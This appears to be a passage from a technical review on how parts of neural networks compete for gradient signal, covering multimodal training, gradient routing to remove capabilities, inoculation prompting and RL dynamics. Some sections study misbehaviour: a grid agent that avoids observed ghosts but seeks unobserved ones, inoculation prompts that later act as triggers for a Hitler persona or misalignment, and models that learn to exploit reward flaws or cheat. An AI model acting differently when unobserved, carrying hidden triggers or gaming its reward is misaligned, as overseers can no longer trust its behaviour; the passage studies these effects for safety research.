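| CREMA-D, video and audio | 51.7% | 52.5% (audio) |
| VGGSound, video and audio | 49.1% | 44.3% (audio) |

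The Kinetics study attributes the drops in accuracy to overfitting. The network trained on both video and audio fitted the training data better than the video-only network but did worse on new videos, and its audio branch overfitted most. The researchers gave each branch its own classifier and loss, alongside the joint loss, and put more weight on losses that improved validation results with little overfitting. Accuracy with video and audio rose to 75.8%. This shows that the audio contained useful information, but because the remedy added losses, the result can't show whether one branch had reduced the training signal reaching the other.

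Peng and colleagues examined the branches more directly by freezing each branch of the joint VGGSound network and training a new classifier on its output. Each branch did worse than a network trained on the same input alone, although the joint network did better than either single-input network. High joint accuracy therefore doesn't show that every branch is well trained.

### A proof of modality competition

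*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that joint training can leave one branch almost untrained for a given class. In the paper's model, each branch has one hidden layer, and the network adds the branches' outputs. For each class, Γ measures how well a branch's best neuron matches the feature the branch needs. Early in training, Γ grows at a rate proportional to Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3.

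With q = 3 and equally strong features, suppose one branch starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.1. The leading branch then removes most of the error, and the proof shows that the other stays near its starting level until training has almost converged. A stronger feature is more likely to be learned first, but the weaker one can be first instead because the starting weights are random.

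The joint network's test error is then approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂,

where pᵣ is the chance that modality r wins and μᵣ is the share of examples in which that modality alone is not informative enough. If μ₁ is 5%, μ₂ is 15%, and the first modality wins 60% of the time, the joint network's error is about 9%. A network trained only on the first modality would have an error of 5%.

The result depends on the activation function, a smoothed rectifier whose slope is close to zero for small inputs. With an ordinary rectifier and the fixed output weights used in the proof, an active neuron's early growth would not depend on its own strength, so a small lead would not multiply. Huang and colleagues also tested a network that classified products from images and text. For some classes, the jointly trained image branch had zero accuracy on its own, even though a separately trained image network had recognized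 them. This fits the prediction, but the experiment didn't test whether changing the starting weights changed which branch won.

### Rebalancing the gradients

Peng and colleagues attribute the weak branches to a form of gradient starvation, in which a branch that already predicts well leaves little error for the other. Their method compares how much probability each branch alone gives to the correct answers. If the stronger branch's total is ρ times the weaker one's, the method multiplies the stronger branch's gradient by

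1 − tanh(αρ).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 2, the factor is 0.24. The weaker branch's gradient is unchanged at that step, but the error falls more slowly, so the weaker branch has longer to learn. The full method also adds random noise to the gradients of both branches, because shrinking a gradient reduces its natural noise.

On CREMA-D, rebalancing alone raised accuracy from 51.7% to 59.0%, and the full method, which also adds noise, raised it to 61.9%. But noise alone raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.2%, more than rebalancing did. On VGGSound, ordinary training gave 49.1%, noise alone 50.3%, and the full method 50.6%. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without rebalancing the branches, which weakens the case that starvation was the main problem.

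Hiding one input at random during training tests for starvation without changing the loss. If audio was starving the video branch, hiding audio should help more than hiding video. On CREMA-D, hiding audio gave 54.4% and hiding video 53.3%, a small difference in the expected direction. On Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of actions that can be both seen and heard, hiding video did better, with 61.3% against 60.3% for hiding audio. Since hiding either input helped, some of the benefit probably comes from reduced overfitting. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a version that hides features of whichever branch is currently dominant.

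Even with the full method, each branch of the joint network still performed worse than the best network trained on that branch's input alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that adjusting the optimization may not be enough and that the way networks combine their inputs may also have to change.

### Recent vision-language models

Current models that answer questions about images often rely too heavily on text. This may be a different problem from the one found earlier, in which one branch learns faster than another during joint training, and *Modal Aphasia* (2025) distinguishes the two. Many vision-language models connect a language model to an image encoder after both have been trained separately, so neither starts joint training from random weights, and the language model begins with a large advantage in predicting text.

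*Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the imbalance as a persistent challenge and notes that models may answer correctly while paying little attention to the image. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the form of the inputs. Image tokens already contain much more meaning than text tokens when they enter the language model. The early layers mainly build up the context of the text, while the image representations change little and are used later.

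These findings concern how trained models process their inputs. *OPD-V* (2026), for example, measures imbalance as the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the text. A low ratio could result from weak gradients to the visual pathway during training or from questions that could be answered from the text alone, and we can't tell which from attention in the finished model.

### Modular architecture and modular function

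Separating parameters does not ensure that each module learns the function its designers intended. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) analyze when it does. In one of their tasks, a network receives three two-valued features of an object, such as size, shape and color, and a separate label for each of the eight possible objects. Some outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object. A network that used only the features to predict the feature-dependent outputs could learn to do so from four random examples 91% of the time, whereas one that relied on the labels would have to see all eight objects.

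A linear network without modules provably always mixes the two kinds of information. Giving each kind of output its own module does not prevent this, because the module for the shared features still receives the object labels as input and learns to use them. The modules specialize fully only if the design separates both the inputs and the outputs. Such a design already contains most of the solution, because the designer has to know which inputs belong together.

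A test with images of three handwritten digits supports part of this. One set of outputs identified each digit, and another had a separate output for every number from 0 to 999. When the two sets shared hidden layers, the network identified digits poorly in new images. When each set had its own hidden layers, the error on individual digits was close to zero, but the whole-number outputs still generalized badly. Splitting only the outputs was enough here, perhaps because the images had no extra label that identified the whole number.

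A modular architecture guarantees where gradients can flow, but the data and the loss determine what each module learns from them. A mixture-of-experts model guarantees even less, because the router learns how to divide the data among the experts while the experts are learning from it.

### From designed modules to circuits that form by themselves

The results on separate branches apply best to circuits whose contributions add at the output, because those circuits also share an error signal. The strategies in Singh and colleagues' small transformer improved each other's components, but branches with separate parameters can't do this, so competition may be stronger between branches than between circuits that share layers.

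Expert collapse carries over less well to ordinary transformers because it depends heavily on top-K selection, which removes an unselected expert's gradient completely. In an ordinary transformer, a weak circuit usually keeps receiving some gradient while there is error left to correct, unless its rectifiers are off. A competitor's lead that could exclude an expert permanently might therefore only delay a weak circuit. The router is still a real example of the gate in the argument about Gibson and colleagues' competing circuits.

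Experts also don't correspond one-to-one with circuits. An expert that handles many narrow domains may contain parts of many circuits, and a circuit that spans several layers may use experts in each of them. In that case, measuring the gradient that reaches an expert doesn't show which circuit received it. Researchers could partly address this by locating a known circuit in a mixture-of-experts model, changing which tokens the router sends to that circuit's experts during training, and checking whether the circuit forms earlier or later.

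## Experiments that change the gradient a part receives

When Gibson and colleagues weakened the gradient through one attention weight, their transformers formed a different circuit. Several training methods also deliberately change the gradient that part of a network receives. Some block the gradient so that only a chosen part of the network can learn from certain examples. Others supply a behavior from outside during training, so little error remains to train the network's own parameters to produce it.

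### Masks on the backward pass

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the error signal by weights, called masks, that depend on the training example. If v is a quantity inside the network and each u is a quantity computed directly from it, the routed error signal at v is

δ̃ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · δ̃ᵤ · ∂u/∂v.

Ordinary backpropagation sets every α to 1. Setting an α to 0 blocks the signal along one connection for that example. In code, this takes one line, which replaces a layer's output h with

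m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h).

Gibson and colleagues used this formula with m = 0.1 on every example, which cut the gradient to a tenth. In gradient routing, m differs between examples, so the person training the network decides which data can update which region.

Such masks can give two regions different objectives in the strict sense. Suppose region A descends the loss on the full dataset, while region B descends the loss on everything except texts on virology. Their updates then generally fail the symmetry test, but only because someone designed the masks to make the regions learn from different data.

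In a small experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Masks allowed digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16, and a penalty discouraged the network from using unnecessary numbers. A separate decoder, trained on the second half alone, could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output was almost the same for every image of 0 to 4. This separation seems unusual because the two groups share most of their features when no masks are used. An encoding learned without masks from only one group still allowed good reconstructions of the other.

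### Removing a capability by deleting a region

The main use of gradient routing is to confine a capability to a known region of the network and then delete that region. Cloud and colleagues first tried this with a 28-million-parameter transformer trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove whatever it learned from the 20% of stories that mention forests or trees. Before training, they added extra neurons to some layers. On selected words in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that most of the learning happened in the extra neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories.

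The method also allows negative learning rates. The original neurons then learn to increase the loss on those words while the extra neurons learn to reduce it, so the two groups have opposed objectives, again by design.

The researchers compared gradient routing with data filtering, which means training a new model without the forest stories. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering was the most robust to later retraining. When some were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of data routed.

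A test on a 700-million-parameter model showed the drawback more clearly. The researchers routed only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the network had come to depend on the region. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further retraining on two biology passages, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the biology texts but only 0.03 above it on web text. The biology figure was almost the same, 0.17, when the 20 routed words were excluded, so the region had learned more about biology than those words.

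### Why unlabeled examples follow labeled ones

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They propose that routing some examples to a region creates useful features there, and that these features also help predict related unlabeled examples, which reduces the error on them. The rest of the network would then have little error from which to learn the same features. This is a form of gradient starvation in which the masks determine which region learns the features first.

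The two-path example from the theory of races shows how strong the effect could be. In it, two paths of two weights each can supply the same answer, and both start at a strength of 0.001. Path A learns from every example, while path B learns only from unlabeled ones. If half the examples have labels, B's strength grows half as fast as A's in percentage terms. By the time the error reaches zero, A supplies 97% of the answer and B only 3%. Deleting A removes nearly all of the answer, even though B could learn from half the data. Filtering out the labeled half would be much less effective, because the network would eventually learn the whole answer from the other half. If only a tenth of the examples have labels, B's share rises to 34%.

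Absorption requires the chosen region to take part in predictions on unlabeled data. One comparison method, DEMix, gives each kind of data its own module and activates only that module. Unlabeled forest stories passed through the module for ordinary stories, so the forest module could not reduce the error on them. As this requirement implies, deleting the forest module removed the model's ability to predict forest stories only when every forest story had a label.

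The researchers also confined the gradient from predicting "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the words most strongly linked to that dimension included related words such as "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", whose gradients the researchers had not confined to it.

### Routing two behaviors in a small game

Cloud and colleagues also applied masks to reinforcement learning. An agent moved on a five-by-five grid with two goal squares, a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted it to reach only the diamond, but they could see which square it reached in only some episodes. The agent could tell in advance which squares were under observation. With ordinary training, the agent lost a point for reaching an observed ghost and gained one for reaching any other goal square. It learned to avoid observed ghosts and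 head for nearby unobserved ones.

The routed agent had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. After an observed episode, the researchers updated only one of the two experts, the one assigned to that square, and trained the gate to select it. After an unobserved episode, they updated the whole network as usual. After training, they used the diamond expert alone. It beat the other methods when the researchers could observe only 1% of squares, and at 5% it did about as well as the others did with six times as much observation.

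The result suggests that absorption can separate behaviors as well as knowledge, since the diamond expert worked in unlabeled situations. But the labels also trained the gate, so the masks on the experts may not explain the whole effect. And deleting an expert leaves a working agent only if the other expert can act alone, which was easy to arrange on this grid.

### Selective gradient masking at larger scale

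Masking the gradient at a neuron's output has two drawbacks. It alters the signal to every earlier layer, and it does not stop the layer's second weight matrix, which comes after the neuron, from learning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore compute the full gradient as usual and then set it to zero for the protected parameters. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and attention heads in each layer for the target knowledge and treats three groups of examples differently:

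| Examples | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target | Whole network | Reserved ones only |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | All |
| Labeled as other | Reserved ones set to zero | All except the reserved ones |

The method in the last row trains the network to work without the reserved parameters, which should reduce the kind of damage that deletion caused in the virology model.

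Shilov and colleagues measured how much target knowledge still reached the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish by deleting the reserved parameters. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, 20% of the Spanish text, were unlabeled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabeled text. By the same definition, data filtering has 100% leakage, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

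They also tested the absorption mechanism by switching off all the masks in a trained model and measuring gradients relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text produced much larger updates than English text in the reserved parameters, but the two languages produced updates of similar size in the other parameters. If the other parameters had completely stopped receiving a signal from Spanish text, it should have produced little gradient there. The measurement is therefore clearer evidence that the reserved parameters attract learning than that the rest of the network stops receiving a signal. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

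In a more realistic test, a 254-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. At equal performance on other subjects, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Restoring the lost knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning after masking, the same as after the stricter filter, but only 50 steps after a method that tries to remove knowledge once training is finished. Masking also slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting 5–6% of the training compute.

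*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers add a small module to each feed-forward layer for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. At deployment, the operator switches modules on or off. The researchers report results as a compute ratio. A model with a ratio of 0.6 on a subject predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training.

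With complete labels, an 800-million-parameter model with routed modules performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. An older approach did about as well with the same compute. It trains a model on general text, then adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each sensitive subject. Confining a capability to one place therefore doesn't require masks during pretraining. But when half the data lost its labels, the compute ratio on subjects the researchers wanted to remove was 0.60 with routed modules and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters.

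Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption but say they haven't investigated it directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss unusual texts, which may resemble the labeled ones less. The general pattern held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened with size, though each method was run only once at the two largest sizes. In their summary of the work, they note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

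### Supplying a trait from outside

A network can also fail to learn something when no gradient is blocked at all. In the two-number example, b learned only what a had not already supplied. Now let s be a contribution that someone adds during training and removes afterwards, so that the loss is

½(b + s − 1)².

If s = 1, the error is zero and b stays at zero, so removing s removes the behavior. If s = 0.8, training brings b to 0.2, and some of the behavior remains after s is removed. If s = 1.5, b goes to −0.5, so removing s leaves a tendency in the opposite direction. Supplying s deliberately starves b of gradient. A shortcut feature that starves another feature normally stays in the network, but here s is removed before anyone uses the model.

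Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes one way to do this, called preventative steering. A persona vector is the difference between a language model's internal activity when its responses show a trait, such as flattery, and when they don't. Steering means adding this vector to push the model toward the trait. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach that trait, and removes the vector afterwards. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this limited the growth of malice, flattery and false statements, with little or no loss of accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Steering against the trait after training also worked, but made the models less capable.

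In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) asked for a trait in the training prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in capitalized Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model tested without it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

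The cross-entropy loss suggests why. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.1%. The error signal at that word's score is then −0.999. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the error signal shrinks to −0.01, about a hundred times smaller. The instruction doesn't make the capital letters more likely, so the error signal that trains the model to use them remains.

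The same method reduced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model harmful in many unrelated situations. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated it on three datasets, one of which contained insecure code, though the model still learned to write that code. A placebo prompt of similar form that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect, so adding an unfamiliar sentence to the prompt is not enough to prevent emergent misalignment.

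In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice uses capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. This supports the idea that the prompt works by changing what the model predicts. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the model's behavior and probabilities, not the gradients for each trait.

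Adapters allow a more controlled version of the experiment. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait and freeze it. They then train a second adapter on the real task while the first is attached, and deploy only the second. The second adapter's loss is therefore conditional on the first adapter, which the researchers can replace. When they replaced it with random weights of the same overall size, the result was similar to ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for the wrong trait gave some protection, but significantly less than the right one.

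In one experiment, every training answer was in French and written in a cipher, so the training data contained no ordinary French. The second adapter still learned to write ordinary French, without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed here because no instruction could make the original model use the cipher. Across nine experiments, the adapters gave the best observed trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. But the uncertainty was wide, and the version that suppressed the unwanted trait most also lost more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did.

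Some developers already use inoculation. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward during production reinforcement learning.

### When the trait comes back

If the external contribution removed all the error, the parameters would learn nothing about the unwanted trait. In practice some error remains, and training can reduce it by linking the trait to the inoculation prompt, which appears in every affected example. The model then seems safe in tests without the prompt but has learned to show the trait when the prompt is present.

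Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculation prompts with a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about their identity. When the researchers trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers when tested without the prompt. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100%, higher than without inoculation. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. A different inoculation prompt made the persona return much less often, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the wording.

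The inoculation prompt in this experiment calls for an unexpected character without specifying which one, so much of the error remains and the parameters can learn the missing detail. If that explanation is right, examples that the prompt already makes likely should cause less of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When another model had written the answers, the inoculation prompt later triggered harmful responses to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself under the same prompt, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with similar wording no longer triggered any. In two other models, the effect grew with the loss on the training answers, which is consistent with the explanation. But training on a model's own answers substantially helped only one of those two, so it isn't a reliable fix.

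The problem also appears when the trigger is an invented word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every prompt that contained the special inoculation token raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. Frozen adapters produced fewer and weaker triggers, perhaps because no user can switch a deleted adapter back on.

Inoculation can also suppress traits the designers want. The prompt about Spanish made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capital letters, and Tan and colleagues could not identify why. The prompt had no such effect on a smaller Qwen model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that a selective version of the method preserves desired traits better and narrows the range of prompts that act as triggers.

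Inoculation and preventative steering change what the network learns by changing how much error is left for training to reduce. Every trainable parameter still follows the same loss, as it did when Pezeshki and colleagues used spectral decoupling to keep one feature from suppressing the learning of another.

### Early data chosen to form a circuit

Researchers can also strengthen the signal to a circuit by choosing which examples come first. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for the parts of an induction head. They estimated how strongly each candidate text would affect the attention components that match the current token with its earlier occurrence. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of selected text before returning to the usual random order. The training set as a whole differed from that of an ordinary run only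 in its order.

Matching developed earlier in the model trained with the selected text. After 82 billion tokens, this model had a lower validation loss than the ordinary model had after 100 billion. It kept its lead to the end of training, long after the selected text had run out, and its final result was better in every subject area tested. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a lead of 18 billion tokens may correspond to only a small difference in loss.

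Two comparisons suggest that the circuit's stage of development mattered. Training on texts chosen for their effect on a partly formed circuit gave 2.6% lower perplexity after 1.2 billion tokens than training on texts chosen for their effect on a finished one. The researchers also trained smaller models, with 160 million parameters, on the same examples in different orders. Starting with texts that exercised the whole circuit and then concentrating on matching worked better than a mixed order or the reverse order, but it didn't improve predictions on web text.

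This is weaker evidence about local gradients than a mask provides, because a text that helps one circuit also trains the rest of the network. The early texts might have taught other useful skills, and the repeated runs were much shorter than 100 billion tokens. Still, strengthening one circuit's early signal coincided with a lower loss for the whole network, so there is no sign here that training the circuit conflicted with training the rest of the network.

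## Reinforcement learning and the computations a reward strengthens

Supervised training gives a network the right answer for every example, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the answers the network produces. The training signal in reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the network already tends to do. A behavior that never occurs can't be rewarded, and a common one has more chances to be strengthened.

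### The policy gradient for one component

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are tokens, and its policy gives each possible response y a probability π(y). For each response that the model samples, the policy gradient changes a component's parameters w in proportion to

A · ∂log π(y)/∂w, where A = r − b.

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and A = r − b is the advantage. The other factor is the component's effect on the log-probability of the response. When A = 1, the update is the same as in supervised training on the model's own response. Any other value of A scales the error signal at every component by that same factor.

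Backpropagation therefore computes how each component affected the response, information that Ott's reinforcement-learning neurons lacked. But the formula doesn't separate the parts of the response that earned the reward from the parts that only appeared alongside them.

Suppose one component decides whether an answer is right and another decides whether it ends with a polite phrase. Each outcome has a probability of 50%, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline is 0.5. When a right answer includes the phrase, the training signal to the phrase's log-odds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25, although the phrase did not affect the reward. When a right answer omits the phrase, the signal is −0.25. The signal to the log-odds of a right answer is +0.25 for every response, because a wrong answer has a negative advantage, which makes wrong answers less likely.

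Averaging over many responses removes most of this accidental credit. The push on the phrase is zero on average, with a typical error of 0.125 when averaged over 4 responses and 0.025 over 100. Averaging doesn't help if both choices depend on the same parameters. If strengthening a component makes both correct answers and polite phrases more likely, training strengthens it because of the correct answers, and the phrase becomes more common too.

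### When two strategies earn the same reward

A second problem remains even with unlimited samples. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from an alignment research group, treats a policy as a softmax over a few actions. The average update to the score of action i is then

πᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the action's probability, rᵢ is its reward, and J is the policy's average reward. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, but the commoner one receives the larger update because the policy samples it more often.

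For example, suppose strategies X and Y both earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 20% and 10%, while failure earns 0. The average reward is 0.3, so X's score initially rises at a rate of 0.14 and Y's at 0.07. Solving the equations for small steps shows that when the policy succeeds 99% of the time, it uses X for about 92.5% of responses and Y for about 6.5%. The ratio of X to Y has grown from 2 to about 14, even though both strategies earn the same reward.

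With finite samples, chance can also create the initial lead. In Geodesic's simulations, X and Y started equally common, yet different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation but did not remove it.

A common strategy can grow faster at first than a rarer one that earns more reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1, with starting probabilities of 20% and 2%. The honest strategy's score initially rises more than seven times as fast. Once the model almost always works honestly, cheating still has an advantage of about 0.2, so its probability slowly rises. In this model, exact gradient ascent always reaches the highest-reward strategy eventually, but a real training run may stop long before then.

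The same argument applies to thoughts that lead to an action. A reward function usually scores the result, not the reasoning behind it. If a wish to help the user and a wish for a high score produce equally good code, both get the same reward, and which one dominates depends largely on how often each occurred at the start. The two wishes could still lead to different behavior in a new situation. Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

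*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a related effect in language models built to contain two policies. In one experiment, the policies were named Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on Bob's questions raised accuracy on them, while accuracy on Alice's fell to 0%, even though both sets contained the same underlying questions. A probe of which policy the model was using shifted almost entirely to Bob. The reward had strengthened a policy that the model then used for both sets, so the failure on Alice's questions doesn't mean the model had lost the knowledge to answer them.

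### Groups of responses with no gradient

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Many versions then divide these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and no component receives a signal from that group.

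If each of G responses independently has a probability p of being right, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For p = 0.25 and G = 4, the probability that all rewards in a group are identical is 0.004 + 0.316, or about 0.32. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much higher share when they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems. In one run, 69% of 800 groups had identical rewards.

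They attribute the difference to uneven difficulty. The formula's curve bends upward, so for a given average success rate, the share of useless groups is smallest when all prompts are equally hard. In the extreme case, a model that always solves a quarter of the prompts and never solves the rest also averages 25%, but every group is useless.

The breakdown of the 69% supports this explanation. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of groups and right in 14.5%. If all prompts were equally hard, one success rate would have to produce both figures, but the first requires a rate of about 14% and the second a rate of about 62%.

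Nie and colleagues also report that, with groups of two at the start of training, the model never solved 57.5% of prompts and always solved 22.5%. These figures probably exaggerate how much the prompts differed in difficulty. Together with the reported average success rate of 32.5% and useless-group rate of 90%, they imply that the model solved nearly all the remaining prompts about half the time, as would happen if each prompt had only two samples. With two samples, the model will usually fail both times on a prompt it solves 20% of the time, so the prompt will appear impossible. If each prompt did have two samples, 80% of the pairs agreed, compared with the 56% expected under equal difficulty, so the prompts still seem to have varied in difficulty.

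To restore the missing signal, the researchers replaced the group average with a fixed baseline, so that every right answer gets +1 and every wrong answer gets −1. When all the answers in a group are wrong, training now makes each of them less likely, which on average raises the chance of a right one. Accuracy on the test problems started at 25.5%, and the table shows accuracy after 200 training steps.

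| Responses per group | Group average as baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The recovery with larger groups fits the explanation, since eight responses to a prompt of middling difficulty are less likely than four to all get the same result. But groups of eight also provide twice as many responses at each step. With groups of eight, the fixed baseline did slightly worse than the group average on a harder set of math problems.

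Much of the large improvement may also come from learning to give short answers in the required form, rather than from getting better at mathematics. Training limited answers to 256 tokens, and the main test accepted only answers that followed a particular marker. In a separate test of 200 questions that allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model answered 81.4% correctly.

### Rewards for partial progress

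Long tasks with rare successes make the problem worse. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) trained a voice agent to handle customer requests by speaking with a simulated caller and using software tools. It sampled a group of four conversations for each task. When only the final result earned a reward, just 16% of groups produced any gradient. If all tasks were equally hard, a success rate of about 4% would produce this figure.

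They then added 0.1 for each tool call that succeeded and subtracted 0.1 for each that failed. In their illustration, four failed conversations that would all have scored zero might now score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The average is 0.125, so training would strengthen whatever made the first conversation more likely and weaken whatever made the second more likely. With these rewards, 99.6% of groups produced a gradient.

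This restores the signal by changing the objective. Apart from a small discount on later rewards, the agent can earn as much from ten successful lookups that achieve nothing as from completing the task. The agent showed little sign of exploiting this. On a separately built test, its success rate rose from 24% to 53% while the average number of turns fell from 26 to 24. The comparison was with the untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the added rewards.

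Prompts with mixed results can also narrow what a model learns. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose few successes came mostly from a few problems. The model collapsed toward those successes under ordinary reinforcement learning. Drawing training responses from a modified version of the policy gave the model more varied successes to learn from and delayed or prevented the collapse.

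### Saturated policies

A policy's gradient can also vanish when the policy becomes too consistent. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, study tasks where success earns 1, a safe fallback such as "I don't know" earns c, and an error earns 0. They prove that as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the policy gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other two.

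Suppose c = 0.4 and the policy succeeds 30% of the time, falls back 40% and errs 30%. Its average reward is 0.46, so by the softmax formula the push on the score for success is 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.16. If the policy instead falls back 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly between success and error, the push is only 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.003. Success still gets a higher reward than falling back, but the push is small because the policy almost never samples success.

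A policy can reach this state because falling back is easier to learn than solving the task. While its attempts succeed less than 40% of the time, falling back for a reward of 0.4 gives a higher average reward than attempting the task, so training makes attempts rarer before the policy has learned to succeed. In a maze experiment, policies trained with GRPO and RLOO were both falling back every time within a few steps. RLOO is a similar method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses in the group. With RLOO, this happened at every tested c of at least 0.3, but at 0.1 the policy almost never fell back. A small Qwen model trained with RLOO on math problems also ended up abstaining every time when c was 0.4.

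The alternative in the same paper maximizes

(1 − c)·log p_S + c·log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E that of an error. The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. In the state with 99% fallbacks, the push on the success score becomes about 0.6, roughly 200 times as large as before. The same math model then answered 21% of the training problems correctly and abstained on 58%.

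Such a large average push still depends on sampling a successful response. If only 0.5% of responses succeed, a group of eight will contain at least one success about 4% of the time, and the other groups provide no direct evidence of how to succeed. Arora and colleagues found that performance improved with more responses per problem, particularly when the fallback reward was high.

### A different meaning of gradient starvation

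Nie and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both use "gradient starvation" to describe groups of responses that all receive the same reward. Pezeshki and colleagues studied a different mechanism, in which learning one useful feature removes the error that would have taught another. A group of four wrong answers produces no gradient for any component of the network because the rewards are identical, even though the model has learned nothing useful for that prompt and could still improve.

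Groups in which every answer is right are closer to the original meaning. The model already has one successful strategy, so the reward does not push it to learn another. In Nie and colleagues' run, these groups made up about a fifth of all groups that produced no gradient.

The term also has a looser use in supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where the gradients from common, easy words outweigh those from rarer words that matter more for reasoning. In that account, the rarer words still have errors to correct, but their gradients make up a small part of the total update.

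### Reward-seeking against local skill

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay that builds on the behavioral selection model, uses a simple model to show how one kind of reasoning could remove the training pressure toward another while the network being trained still has something to learn. The essay examines when reinforcement learning favors reward-seeking, meaning habitual reasoning about how to obtain reward, over local skill, a set of habits that earn reward in one environment without any thought about reward.

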